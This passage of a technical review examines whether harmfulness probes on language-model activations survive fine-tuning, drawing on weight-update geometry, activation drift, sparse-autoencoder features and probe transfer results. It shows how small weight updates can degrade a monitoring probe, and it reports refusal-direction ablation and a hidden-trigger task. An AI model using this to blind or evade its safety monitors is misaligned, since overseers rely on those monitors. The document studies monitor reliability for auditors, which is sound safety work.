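Neither the remixing part of the update nor the remainder accounts for the gains on its own. Klear-Reasoner's base model scored 21.2. It scored 9.5 with only the remixing part, 9.7 with only the remainder, and 56.1 with both.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the principal directions?

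Qi and colleagues found no clean geometric difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a sharp one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues counted how many weights had exactly the same stored value before and after training. RLVR left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. In the Klear-Reasoner pipeline, the SFT stage left 0.6% of weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5% unchanged.

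Much of this contrast comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 is rounded away. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam would need roughly 30 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed. They also cite work in which storing the weights at higher precision had the same effect.

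Their main claim is that SFT rotated the subspace spanned by a weight matrix's strongest singular vectors much more than RLVR did. They also identified "principal weights", the entries that are largest when one rebuilds the matrix from only its strongest singular components. RLVR changed these entries less often than chance would predict.

Zhu and colleagues propose a three-part explanation. RLVR trains the model on its own attempts, which keeps its output probabilities close to their current values at each step and so limits the step's size. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the step away from principal directions, where changes would disturb the model most. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

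The mathematics supports the limit on size better than the steering. If $\theta$ is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces of the $k$ strongest directions, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the update's largest gain. This holds for any update, whichever method produced it. A small update rotates well-separated principal directions only a little, even if it makes no attempt to avoid them.

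Rounding could also make RLVR seem to avoid principal weights even if the unrounded changes were the same everywhere. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. Excluding the small principal weights reduced the overlap further, which would also be expected if rounding were the cause.

Zhu and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment, in which they ran RLVR while allowing only some of the weights to change. Training only the principal half gave the worst results of any selection they tried. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary RLVR. They also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA under RLVR, and at high learning rates it often collapsed earlier. Rounding may have contributed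 to the first result, but together the results suggest that RLVR doesn't need the principal directions and may do worse when confined to them.

Separate RLVR runs from the same model tend to change the same weight entries. Zhu and colleagues also rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers without altering the model's function, and the agreement between runs fell to chance in those layers. They conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the pattern. The test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the same functional update would occupy different entries after such a rotation, so some loss of agreement was inevitable.

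### Why the measurements conflict

The most important difference between the studies is probably the size of the updates. Rotation grows with update size, but Qi and colleagues report shares relative to each update's own size. In their data, the two methods produce updates of unequal size. Stable rank in the table is the squared Frobenius norm of the update divided by its largest squared singular value, which is roughly the number of directions over which the update spreads.

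| Base model | Size of SFT update, relative to weights | Size of later RL update | Stable rank, SFT | Stable rank, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 82 | 11–19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 0.2% | 278 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 3.0% | 0.2% | 64 | 18 |
| MiMo-7B | 18.9% | 0.3% | 382 | 69 |

The Qwen3-8B row is the Klear-Reasoner pipeline, one of those in which Zhu and colleagues found much more rotation after SFT. The SFT update there was about 145 times as large as the reinforcement-learning update, so more rotation would be expected even if the two methods didn't differ in which directions they tend to change. The comparison closest to equal size is on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On average over the matrices, an SFT update of 0.6% moved singular values by at most 0.04% of the largest one, and a reinforcement-learning update of 0.5% moved them by at most 0.02%. This gap is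 far smaller than in the other comparisons, though one pair of runs can't settle whether the methods favor different directions.

The studies also use different definitions. Qi and colleagues remove the diagonal, which contains weak routes as well as strong ones, and keep the rest, including any mixing among the strongest routes. In the two-by-two example, $\Delta W'$ is entirely off the diagonal but responds only to $v_1$, the matrix's principal input. Removing the diagonal therefore doesn't test whether updates along principal directions matter.

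Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a more direct test for SFT. They removed the response of each update to the matrix's leading input directions, enough of them to account for half of its squared singular values:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^\top).$$

After maths training of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score by 2.85 points on maths and 2.26 on other tasks. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the gains were 2.41 and 1.52. Moving the weights partway back to the base model did less well, and on the larger model it lowered both averages. SFT seems to change how matrices respond to their principal inputs, but much of that change is unnecessary for the task. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues about where SFT changes the weights and, more loosely, with Qi and colleagues about what the gains require.

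Some of the conflict may come from measuring updates from the wrong starting checkpoint. The most striking evidence that the training method doesn't matter comes from two UniReason models, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues found that the remixing parts of the two models' updates had a cosine of 0.98, against 0.15 or less for other pairs trained separately from a shared base. They measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, but Zhu and colleagues list the starting point as Qwen3-14B-Base, an earlier checkpoint. If Zhu and colleagues are right, both measured updates include the same large difference between the two Qwen checkpoints, which would make them look alike whatever the training had done.

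The update sizes fit this suspicion. The reinforcement-learning update appears to be 8.3% of the weights' size, while most others that start from a base model are between 0.1% and 0.5%. The only other update near 8% is SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B's, and there too the papers name different starting points. A shared offset of about 8% would produce the reported cosine if UniReason's own SFT update were 1–2% of the weights' size and its reinforcement-learning update under 1%. Without this pair, Qi and colleagues still find no clean separation between the methods, but they no longer have their example of nearly identical updates.

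In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) also report nearly identical changes from SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on an arithmetic card game, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. In a first-layer MLP matrix, the rotation-angle curves for the two stages coincided, rising from 25–30° to nearly 90°. Other matrices showed the same trend.

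Their method could produce this agreement by itself. The reinforcement learning started from the SFT checkpoint, but their formula compares a fine-tuned matrix with the base model. If they used that formula for both curves, the second curve includes all the rotation from SFT plus the effect of reinforcement learning, which is usually tiny by comparison. They also kept all the singular vectors instead of the strongest few. Because principal angles compare whole subspaces, the result doesn't isolate what happened to the strongest directions.

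Equal angles also don't imply equal directions. When Jin and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of their RL-trained Llama with those of the SFT model it started from, accuracy on a changed version of the game fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. The same swap in Qwen lowered accuracy only from 19.8% to 19.0%. At least in Llama, reinforcement learning had usefully changed the directions, which the overlapping curves did not show.

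Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found that reinforcement-learning updates to vision-language models were concentrated in fewer directions than SFT updates, especially in the middle and late layers. The stable ranks that Qi and colleagues measured show a similar pattern. In eight of their ten chains with an SFT stage and a later stage, the later update had the lower stable rank. Some of those later stages used preference tuning, so this isn't a pure comparison of SFT with RLVR.

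The task itself may not require a weight update spread across many directions. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that full SFT on refusals produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, but rank-one LoRA made the models about as safe as full SFT did.

A small part of an update can also have a large effect. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, studied RLVR updates whose strongest singular direction holds little of the total squared size. They cite earlier work in which this direction alone, scaled up to the size of the full update, reproduced nearly all of the reasoning gain. In their own tests, discarding the rest of the update usually lowered scores for safety and instruction-following. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the safety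 score fell from 82.3 to 78.5. Scaling up the direction increases its effect, so these results don't measure how much it contributed within the original update. But they show that a direction's share of $\Delta W$ is a poor guide to its influence on behaviour, and the same could be true of its influence on a harmfulness probe.

### A minor direction for the matrix can be the one a probe reads

It is tempting to conclude from Zhu and colleagues that reinforcement learning leaves probes alone because it avoids the principal directions. That doesn't follow. Take

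$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a probe that reads only the second output, so $w = (0,\,1)$. Now compare three updates:

$$\Delta W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Update A raises the principal gain from 10 to 15 and has no effect on the probe. Update B is a tenth as large and does not change the principal route, but it multiplies every probe score by 1.5. If the safe prompts' scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before update B, a threshold that flagged 1% of them would now flag 6%.

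Update C adds the first input to the second output. It barely changes the singular values, which go from 10 and 1 to 10.05 and 0.995, and the cosine between the old and new values is above 0.999999. But the update also adds the first input's noise to the probe's score. If the classes differ only in the second input, both inputs have independent noise of equal strength, and the probe starts with an AUC of 0.90, the AUC falls to 0.82. Nearly unchanged singular values therefore don't guarantee that the probe still works.

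The probe in this example is less contrived than it may seem. Suppose instead that the classes differ equally in both inputs, again with equal and independent noise. At the output of $W$, the mean difference is proportional to $(10,\,1)$, only 6° from the principal direction. But the noise in the first output is also ten times as strong, and the Fisher discriminant corrects for this:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1/100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

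The best probe is 84° from the principal direction and puts ten times as much weight on the weak output as on the strong one. An update that avoids the matrix's principal outputs would then change activations almost exactly along the direction the probe reads, and only slightly along the mean difference.

A probe on the residual stream is a milder case because dozens of matrices write to the stream, each with its own principal directions. A minor output direction for one matrix can be a major one for another, and no single matrix determines the noise. The probe may read along strong directions, weak ones or a mixture. Tsatsos found that activations barely moved under reinforcement learning in some models. The small size of the updates explains this at least as well as their distance from the principal directions.

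## How far activations move and which features change

An auditor who has the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can measure how far activations move by running the same text through both models and comparing the two vectors at each token. The usual summary is the average cosine between them. This approach goes back to studies of BERT, a language model widely used at the time. Merchant and colleagues (2020) used such measures and found that fine-tuning BERT mostly affects its top layers. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that a cosine can depend mostly on a few of the vector's dimensions.

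### What a high cosine can hide

The cosine between two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to it in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose activations have 768 coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied over 99% of the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If fine-tuning left that coordinate at 180 and replaced the other 767 with unrelated values of the same spread, the cosine between old and new activations would still be about 0.99.

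The coordinates that dominated the cosine similarity did not dominate the models' predictions. Standardising every coordinate to mean zero and equal spread largely fixes this problem.

Newer models have even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They occur in fixed coordinates and at a few kinds of token, such as the first one in a text, and their values hardly depend on the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to one fixed input channel of one feed-forward block. Fine-tuning could therefore easily leave them in place while changing much else.

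Some models predict text almost as well without massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these activations to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose from 5 to about 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 9.8 to 10.2 in Gemma 3 1B.

A cosine of 0.96 also allows more movement than it seems. If an activation keeps its length, a cosine of $c$ means it has moved by $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length, or 28% for a cosine of 0.96. Suppose activations have 1,152 coordinates and length 100, and a probe has an AUC of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 1 in the scores of each class. If each prompt's activation moves 28 units in its own random direction, its score typically changes by about 0.8. This noise lowers the AUC to 0.84.

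### Sparse features in Gemma 3 1B

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared the raw cosine with a more detailed measure. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B in four separate runs, one per task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three runs used 2,000 training examples each, and the tool-calling run used 50.

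Chopra then passed the activations from before and after training through the same sparse autoencoder, which Google had trained on the original model. The autoencoder has 262,144 features, only a few of which are active for any one token. The table compares the cosines of the raw activations with those of the feature values, at one early and one late layer of the 26.

| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
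|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations mask a substantial change in meaning. But the way the autoencoder works could produce much of this gap by itself. Before computing any features, it subtracts a fixed vector, which may remove much of what all activations have in common. Suppose this common part makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning doesn't change it. If the remaining 10% has a cosine of $c$ between the two models, the raw cosine is

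$$0.9 + 0.1\,c.$$

A raw cosine of 0.96 then means that $c$ is only 0.60, close to the 0.557 in the table. The assumed 90% is close to the value for GPT-2's last layer, where the average cosine between random tokens was 0.885. This average is roughly the share of squared length that tokens have in common.

Thresholds can widen the gap further. Each feature in this autoencoder has a value of zero unless its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and fine-tuning raises the input by 2%, from 9.9 to 10.1, the feature's value jumps from 0 to 10.1.

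Chopra did not run a control that moves the original activations the same distance in random directions and measures how far the feature cosine falls. Without it, the results can't show whether SFT changes features more than any other movement of that size would. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which studies a model that matches images with text, gives some reason for caution. A penalty during fine-tuning kept CLIP's activations so close to the originals that their CKA was 1.0, yet the feature overlap was only 0.67. Without the penalty, the original dictionary "effectively collapses" on the fine-tuned activations.

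To find the main directions of movement, Chopra took the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning for up to 2,000 tokens per task and layer, subtracted the average difference, and applied an SVD. The top direction accounted for 68–89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, compared with 17–33% at layer 22. A few tokens with massive activations could produce such a dominant direction, so this doesn't necessarily mean that early layers change more simply.

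To see which features these directions affect, Chopra pushed the original activations along each one by one standard deviation of the movement and recorded which features switched on or off. For each outlier direction, meaning one that switched unusually many features, the analysis kept only the ten switched most often. Safety training had 30 such features at layer 7, which no other task exceeded, and 10 at layer 22. These counts reflect three outlier directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines for WildJailbreak instead suggest a larger change at layer 22 than at layer 7.

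Chopra found that training also switched features unrelated to the task, such as features for computer code after MultiNLI training. That finding is based on four of ten features at layer 22, and again there are no random directions for comparison.

### Old features in new patterns

Another test is whether an autoencoder trained on the base model can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. If fine-tuning had created many new features, the reconstruction should be poor. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained an autoencoder at each of three depths in every base model, with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token.

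Applying these autoencoders to chat models on chat text increased the unexplained variance by 7–8%. Most of the increase came from the text rather than from fine-tuning, since replacing ordinary web text with chat conversations added about 5% in the base model and switching to the chat model added only 2–3%. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in its pretraining data.

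One possible explanation is that the activations barely moved. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of all tokens. On these tokens, 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the old features remain useful but respond to different text or with different strength.

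The evidence for different patterns is better than the evidence against new features. A new feature that accounts for 1% of the variance could be part of the 2–3% increase and still strongly affect behaviour. The selected tokens are also the ones that moved most, and again nobody measured how much overlap would remain after a random movement of that size.

A case study of refusals in Gemma-2-2B gives stronger evidence. Galichin and colleagues computed the chat model's refusal direction, the mean difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then picked the 64 dictionary features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 that responded most to them in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

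They combined each set of features into the best approximation of the refusal direction. The approximation from the chat model's list had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real direction. But removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real direction did. The approximation from the base model's list had a cosine of 0.34, and removing it left about 70% of answers safe. The base model had no chat template, so the difference in prompt format may explain some of the change in which features respond. Still, the features that control refusal in the chat model were already in the base dictionary, and most of them weren't the ones that responded most to harmful requests before fine-tuning.

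*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths mainly shifted a small subset of the features at layer 25. It links these features to mathematical ability by setting them to zero and measuring accuracy.

Dictionaries transfer well to some fine-tuned models and poorly to others. One trained on base Mistral-7B continued to work on a version fine-tuned for mathematics. For a sample of 1,000 features, the correlation between a feature's values before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.96. For the first-generation Gemma 2B and a descendant fine-tuned on Python code, it averaged 0.39, and the dictionary's squared error on the new activations was about 11 times their variance. The coding model came from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. The raw cosine averaged 0.66 for Gemma but was close to 1 for Mistral,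 so a low cosine can indicate poor transfer even though a high one is only weak evidence of good transfer.

Unlike Galichin and colleagues, Prasanth K (2026) concludes in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that LoRA adapters use directions largely separate from the base model's features. Prasanth K trained autoencoders on the difference between adapted and original activations in Gemma-2-9B, then compared each autoencoder feature with all 16,384 features in an existing dictionary for the base model. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match was only about 0.066.

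That is almost exactly what random directions would give. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.017 with any one feature, but the largest of 16,384 such cosines is usually near 0.066. Prasanth K compared the result with zero instead of with this random baseline. The average angle of 74° between the main subspaces of the two dictionaries is also close to the 77° expected for random subspaces.

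The base dictionary also reconstructed the differences badly, with errors larger than the differences themselves. This is weak evidence of new features, because the dictionary was built for whole activations. The autoencoder subtracts the part that activations have in common, and a difference between two activations lacks that part.

### Constant shifts and changes that depend on the prompt

For a probe, it matters less which features moved than whether they moved in the same way for every prompt. Let $\delta(x)$ be the movement of the activation for prompt $x$, and split it into its average $\bar\delta$ over all prompts and a remainder $r(x)$. The score then changes by

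$$w\cdot\delta(x) = w\cdot\bar\delta + w\cdot r(x).$$

The part of the activation change that is the same for every input can make an old threshold fail, but only the part that varies between inputs can change the ranking and therefore the AUC. Chopra subtracted the average difference in the drift analysis, so its directions describe only the part that varies.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied the constant part of the activation change. They examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as documents containing false facts about baking, or bad medical advice. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, then averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

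The average differences revealed the topic of the training. When Minder and colleagues translated the baking model's average difference into words, they got terms such as "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke, the model wrote about cakes. They gave this information to an AI agent without telling it the training topic, and it identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

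Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. When they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component, all three models they tested predicted the training documents less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better.

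Mixing other text into the training data weakens the shift. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and at a one-to-one ratio the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. In some cases, the models also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces, so these results shouldn't be read as typical of ordinary fine-tuning. But an auditor of a narrowly fine-tuned model can still expect activations to shift, even on prompts unrelated to the training topic. Whether the shift changes a probe's scores depends on $w\cdot\bar\delta$, which Minder and colleagues did not measure for any harmfulness probe.

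Fine-tuning can move activations along a single direction without adding the same vector at every token. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. In one task the model learned always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and could then identify itself as risk-taking or cautious. The adapter could write along 64 directions but used almost only one. The vectors it added at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, nearly all had cosines close to 1 or $-1$ with one another.

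These cosines don't show whether the adapter's additions have the same size, or even the same sign, at every token. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, where $w = (1,\,2)$ and the average scores are 3 apart, suppose training moves activations only along $(0,\,1)$, in either direction. If every prompt moves by 0.75, all scores rise by 1.5 and the AUC doesn't change. If safe prompts move by 0.75 and unsafe prompts by $-0.75$, the average scores coincide and the AUC falls to 0.5.

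Wang, Engels and colleagues got closer to a constant shift by training a single vector, added at fixed positions such as the last token before the answer. On their tests of generalisation, this did at least as well as LoRA, except in a task with a hidden trigger. Constant vectors can also account for much of what reinforcement learning achieves in mathematics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only such vectors brought improvements similar to full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. These results show that constant shifts are often enough to produce the trained behaviour, though ordinary fine-tuning may produce it in another way.

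Even a constant shift can have different effects on different prompts in later layers. In the hidden-trigger task, the model had to choose risky options only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues added the same vector to the last token whether or not the phrase was there, and the model still learned the distinction almost perfectly on prompts like those in training. The vector seems to have changed which earlier tokens the later attention layers drew on, so that the phrase affected the model's choice when it was present. A probe's scores at the layer where the vector is added would therefore all shift by the same amount, while scores from a probe several layers later could change order.

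### Linear maps from base to fine-tuned activations

The part of the movement that depends on the prompt may still follow a simple rule. If fine-tuning changes each activation $x$ to $Mx + c$, for some fixed matrix $M$ and vector $c$, then the old probe in effect reads the direction $M^\top w$ in the original activations instead of $w$. The same rule applies when carrying a probe between models. If $M$ is invertible, an auditor who knows $M$ and $c$ can correct the probe and recover the old scores exactly. How well this correction works in practice depends on how much of the change fits this linear form.

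O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, fitted such maps, which they call task matrices, for RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) and CLIP's image encoder, each fine-tuned on a range of classification tasks. A task matrix takes a summary token's activation at some layer of the base model and estimates that token's activation at the last layer of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's classifier then turns the estimate into an answer. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, on four of the seven text tasks. "No map" means applying the fine-tuned classifier directly to the base model's last-layer activation.

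| Task | No map | Linear probe | Task matrix | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets (6 classes) | 25.5 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 91.4 |
| Sentence inference (3 classes) | 33.7 | 71.2 | 76.3 | 88.7 |
| Flight queries (18 classes) | 18.6 | 89.3 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Banking queries (77 classes) | 1.7 | 64.3 | 83.2 | 92.0 |

On HANS, another test of sentence inference, the task matrix reached 96.8% and the fine-tuned model 100%. O'Brien and colleagues take such results as evidence of a linear relationship between base and fine-tuned models.

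The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, because they mainly show how well a linear probe can read the answer from the base model's activations. A linear classifier applied to the output of a linear map is itself a linear classifier, so each task matrix amounts to a probe on the base model. The task matrix also had an advantage over the ordinary probe in the table, because it used whichever layer worked best, while the ordinary probe always read the last layer. For the banking queries, the best layer was one of the first few.

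A high accuracy doesn't show that the map reproduces the fine-tuned activations, either. The map's estimate only has to give the correct class the highest score, so it could be wrong along every direction the classifier ignores. A harmfulness probe might read one of those directions. O'Brien and colleagues scored their maps by accuracy and did not report how much of the activation variance the maps explained.

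On the emotion task, the best map from any layer scored 25 points below the fine-tuned model. If the two models' last layers had differed only by a linear change, the map could have matched the fine-tuned model, given enough data. Much of what fine-tuning contributed on this task was therefore probably non-linear.

In the column without a map, accuracy on sentence inference is at chance, but this doesn't show that an auditor's old probe would fail if reused unchanged on the new model. The test applies a classifier trained with the new model to the old activations, and fine-tuning could have created directions for that classifier that the base model never used. An auditor would do the reverse, applying an old probe to the new activations, and that probe reads a direction that already carried information before fine-tuning.

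A more direct test for probes would predict the fine-tuned model's activations from the original model's at the same layer, using three maps: the identity, the identity plus a constant vector, and a full linear map. The increase in explained variance from the first map to the second would measure the constant shift, and the increase from the second to the third would measure the change that depends linearly on the prompt's original activation. No linear correction to a probe can undo the change that the full map leaves unexplained, but that change harms the probe only if some of it lies along $w$.

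## Whether probes and steering vectors still work after fine-tuning

An auditor with labelled prompts can check whether an old probe still works by running it on the fine-tuned model and counting its errors, without needing a map between the two models' activations. In most published tests of this kind, old probes ranked examples about as well after fine-tuning as before. In one of the exceptions, the probe failed even though no weights had changed.

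### Harmfulness probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos trained a harmfulness probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base. One was the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into the base, and the other was the instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's developer. All models in a family received the same tokens, without a chat template. The probe read the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens.

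The table shows AUCs on XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained the "new probe" on the successor with the same prompts. The rotation is the angle between the base model's mean difference and the successor's.

| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Old probe | New probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
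| | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 between the base model and its successors. This slightly understates the loss from reusing the probe, because the classes were easier to separate in all eight successors. The old probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new probe's. For many audits, that loss is small enough to justify reusing the old probe instead of collecting labelled prompts again.

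The probes also transferred on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors that contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The largest gain was on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, where the old probe's AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.755. Retraining would also have helped most on this model, where a new probe reached 0.815.

Some losses were larger than these averages. When Tsatsos fixed the layer in advance, the Llama probe lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events. The confidence intervals for the distilled models include average losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because the eight test rounds share most of their training data. All four distilled models were made with the same recipe, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of distillation.

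Tsatsos also looked at models from SimpleRL-Zoo, whose developers trained them from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. This training moved activations by only 0.6–1.8% of their length. The mean difference had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. In the distilled models, activations had cosines of only 0.79 to 0.96 with the originals. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main comparison because they had changed too little to show whether a probe survives change. Longer reinforcement learning might move activations much further.

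### Rotation is a poor guide to lost accuracy

In Tsatsos's results, larger rotations did not go with larger losses in AUC. The four distilled models had rotations of 30° to 35°, and AUC rose in some and fell in others.

The rotation also showed no sign of being specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos computed 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, the labels came from every possible split of the eight groups of test prompts into two sets of four. The other three labels were whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the harmfulness direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions in three families and slightly less in the fourth, by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. The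 35 group directions are all combinations of the same eight group averages, so they are far from 35 independent controls.

If the activations for each class form a round cloud, the old probe should keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the available separation when the direction rotates by an angle $\theta$. In the distilled Llama, a 35° rotation would lower the AUC from the new probe's 0.930 to about 0.89, close to the old probe's measured 0.897.

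In the distilled models, the old probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% that the angles predicted. This would make sense if part of the rotation lay in the probe's null space. But the excess was clearly above zero in only one of the four families, and in the instruction-tuned models it was positive in two and negative in two. The evidence that old probes beat the cosine prediction is therefore weak, though there is much better evidence that they lose little accuracy.

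The same mismatch is more extreme in a vision model. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied the image model DINOv3 before and after fine-tuning to tell individual gorillas apart. The training used no labels for sex or age, but probes on the fine-tuned model could predict both for gorillas it had never seen, with AUCs of up to 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. The original model already separated the sexes about as well.

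Nolting and colleagues then compared the two models' sex probes layer by layer. The cosine between their weight vectors fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Probes applied directly to the other model still worked well through most of the network and deteriorated only near the output. If each class's activations varied equally in every direction, a cosine of 0.25 would reduce an AUC of 0.91 to about 0.63, so the loss near the output isn't surprising. The strong transfer in the layers before it is harder to explain, because the vectors had already diverged considerably there.

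Part of the answer may be that two trained probes can differ even when the activations haven't changed. If several directions separate the classes almost equally well, small differences in the data determine which one a probe learns. Tsatsos found cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77 between the weight vectors of the base and distilled models' probes, but warns that these cosines don't measure rotation, because nobody had measured how much two probes trained on a single model would differ. The same caution applies to the gorilla probes.

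The layer-by-layer pattern may not carry over to language models either. Tsatsos applied a simpler mean-difference reader at every layer of all eight successors. The largest drop in AUC was 0.030, at layer 24 of the 32-layer distilled Llama. One possible but untested explanation is that the gorilla model's last layers had to learn a new kind of output, a representation of individual identity, whereas a distilled language model still predicts the next token.

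### The old threshold and harmless prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos's probes have a natural threshold at a score of zero, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. At that threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

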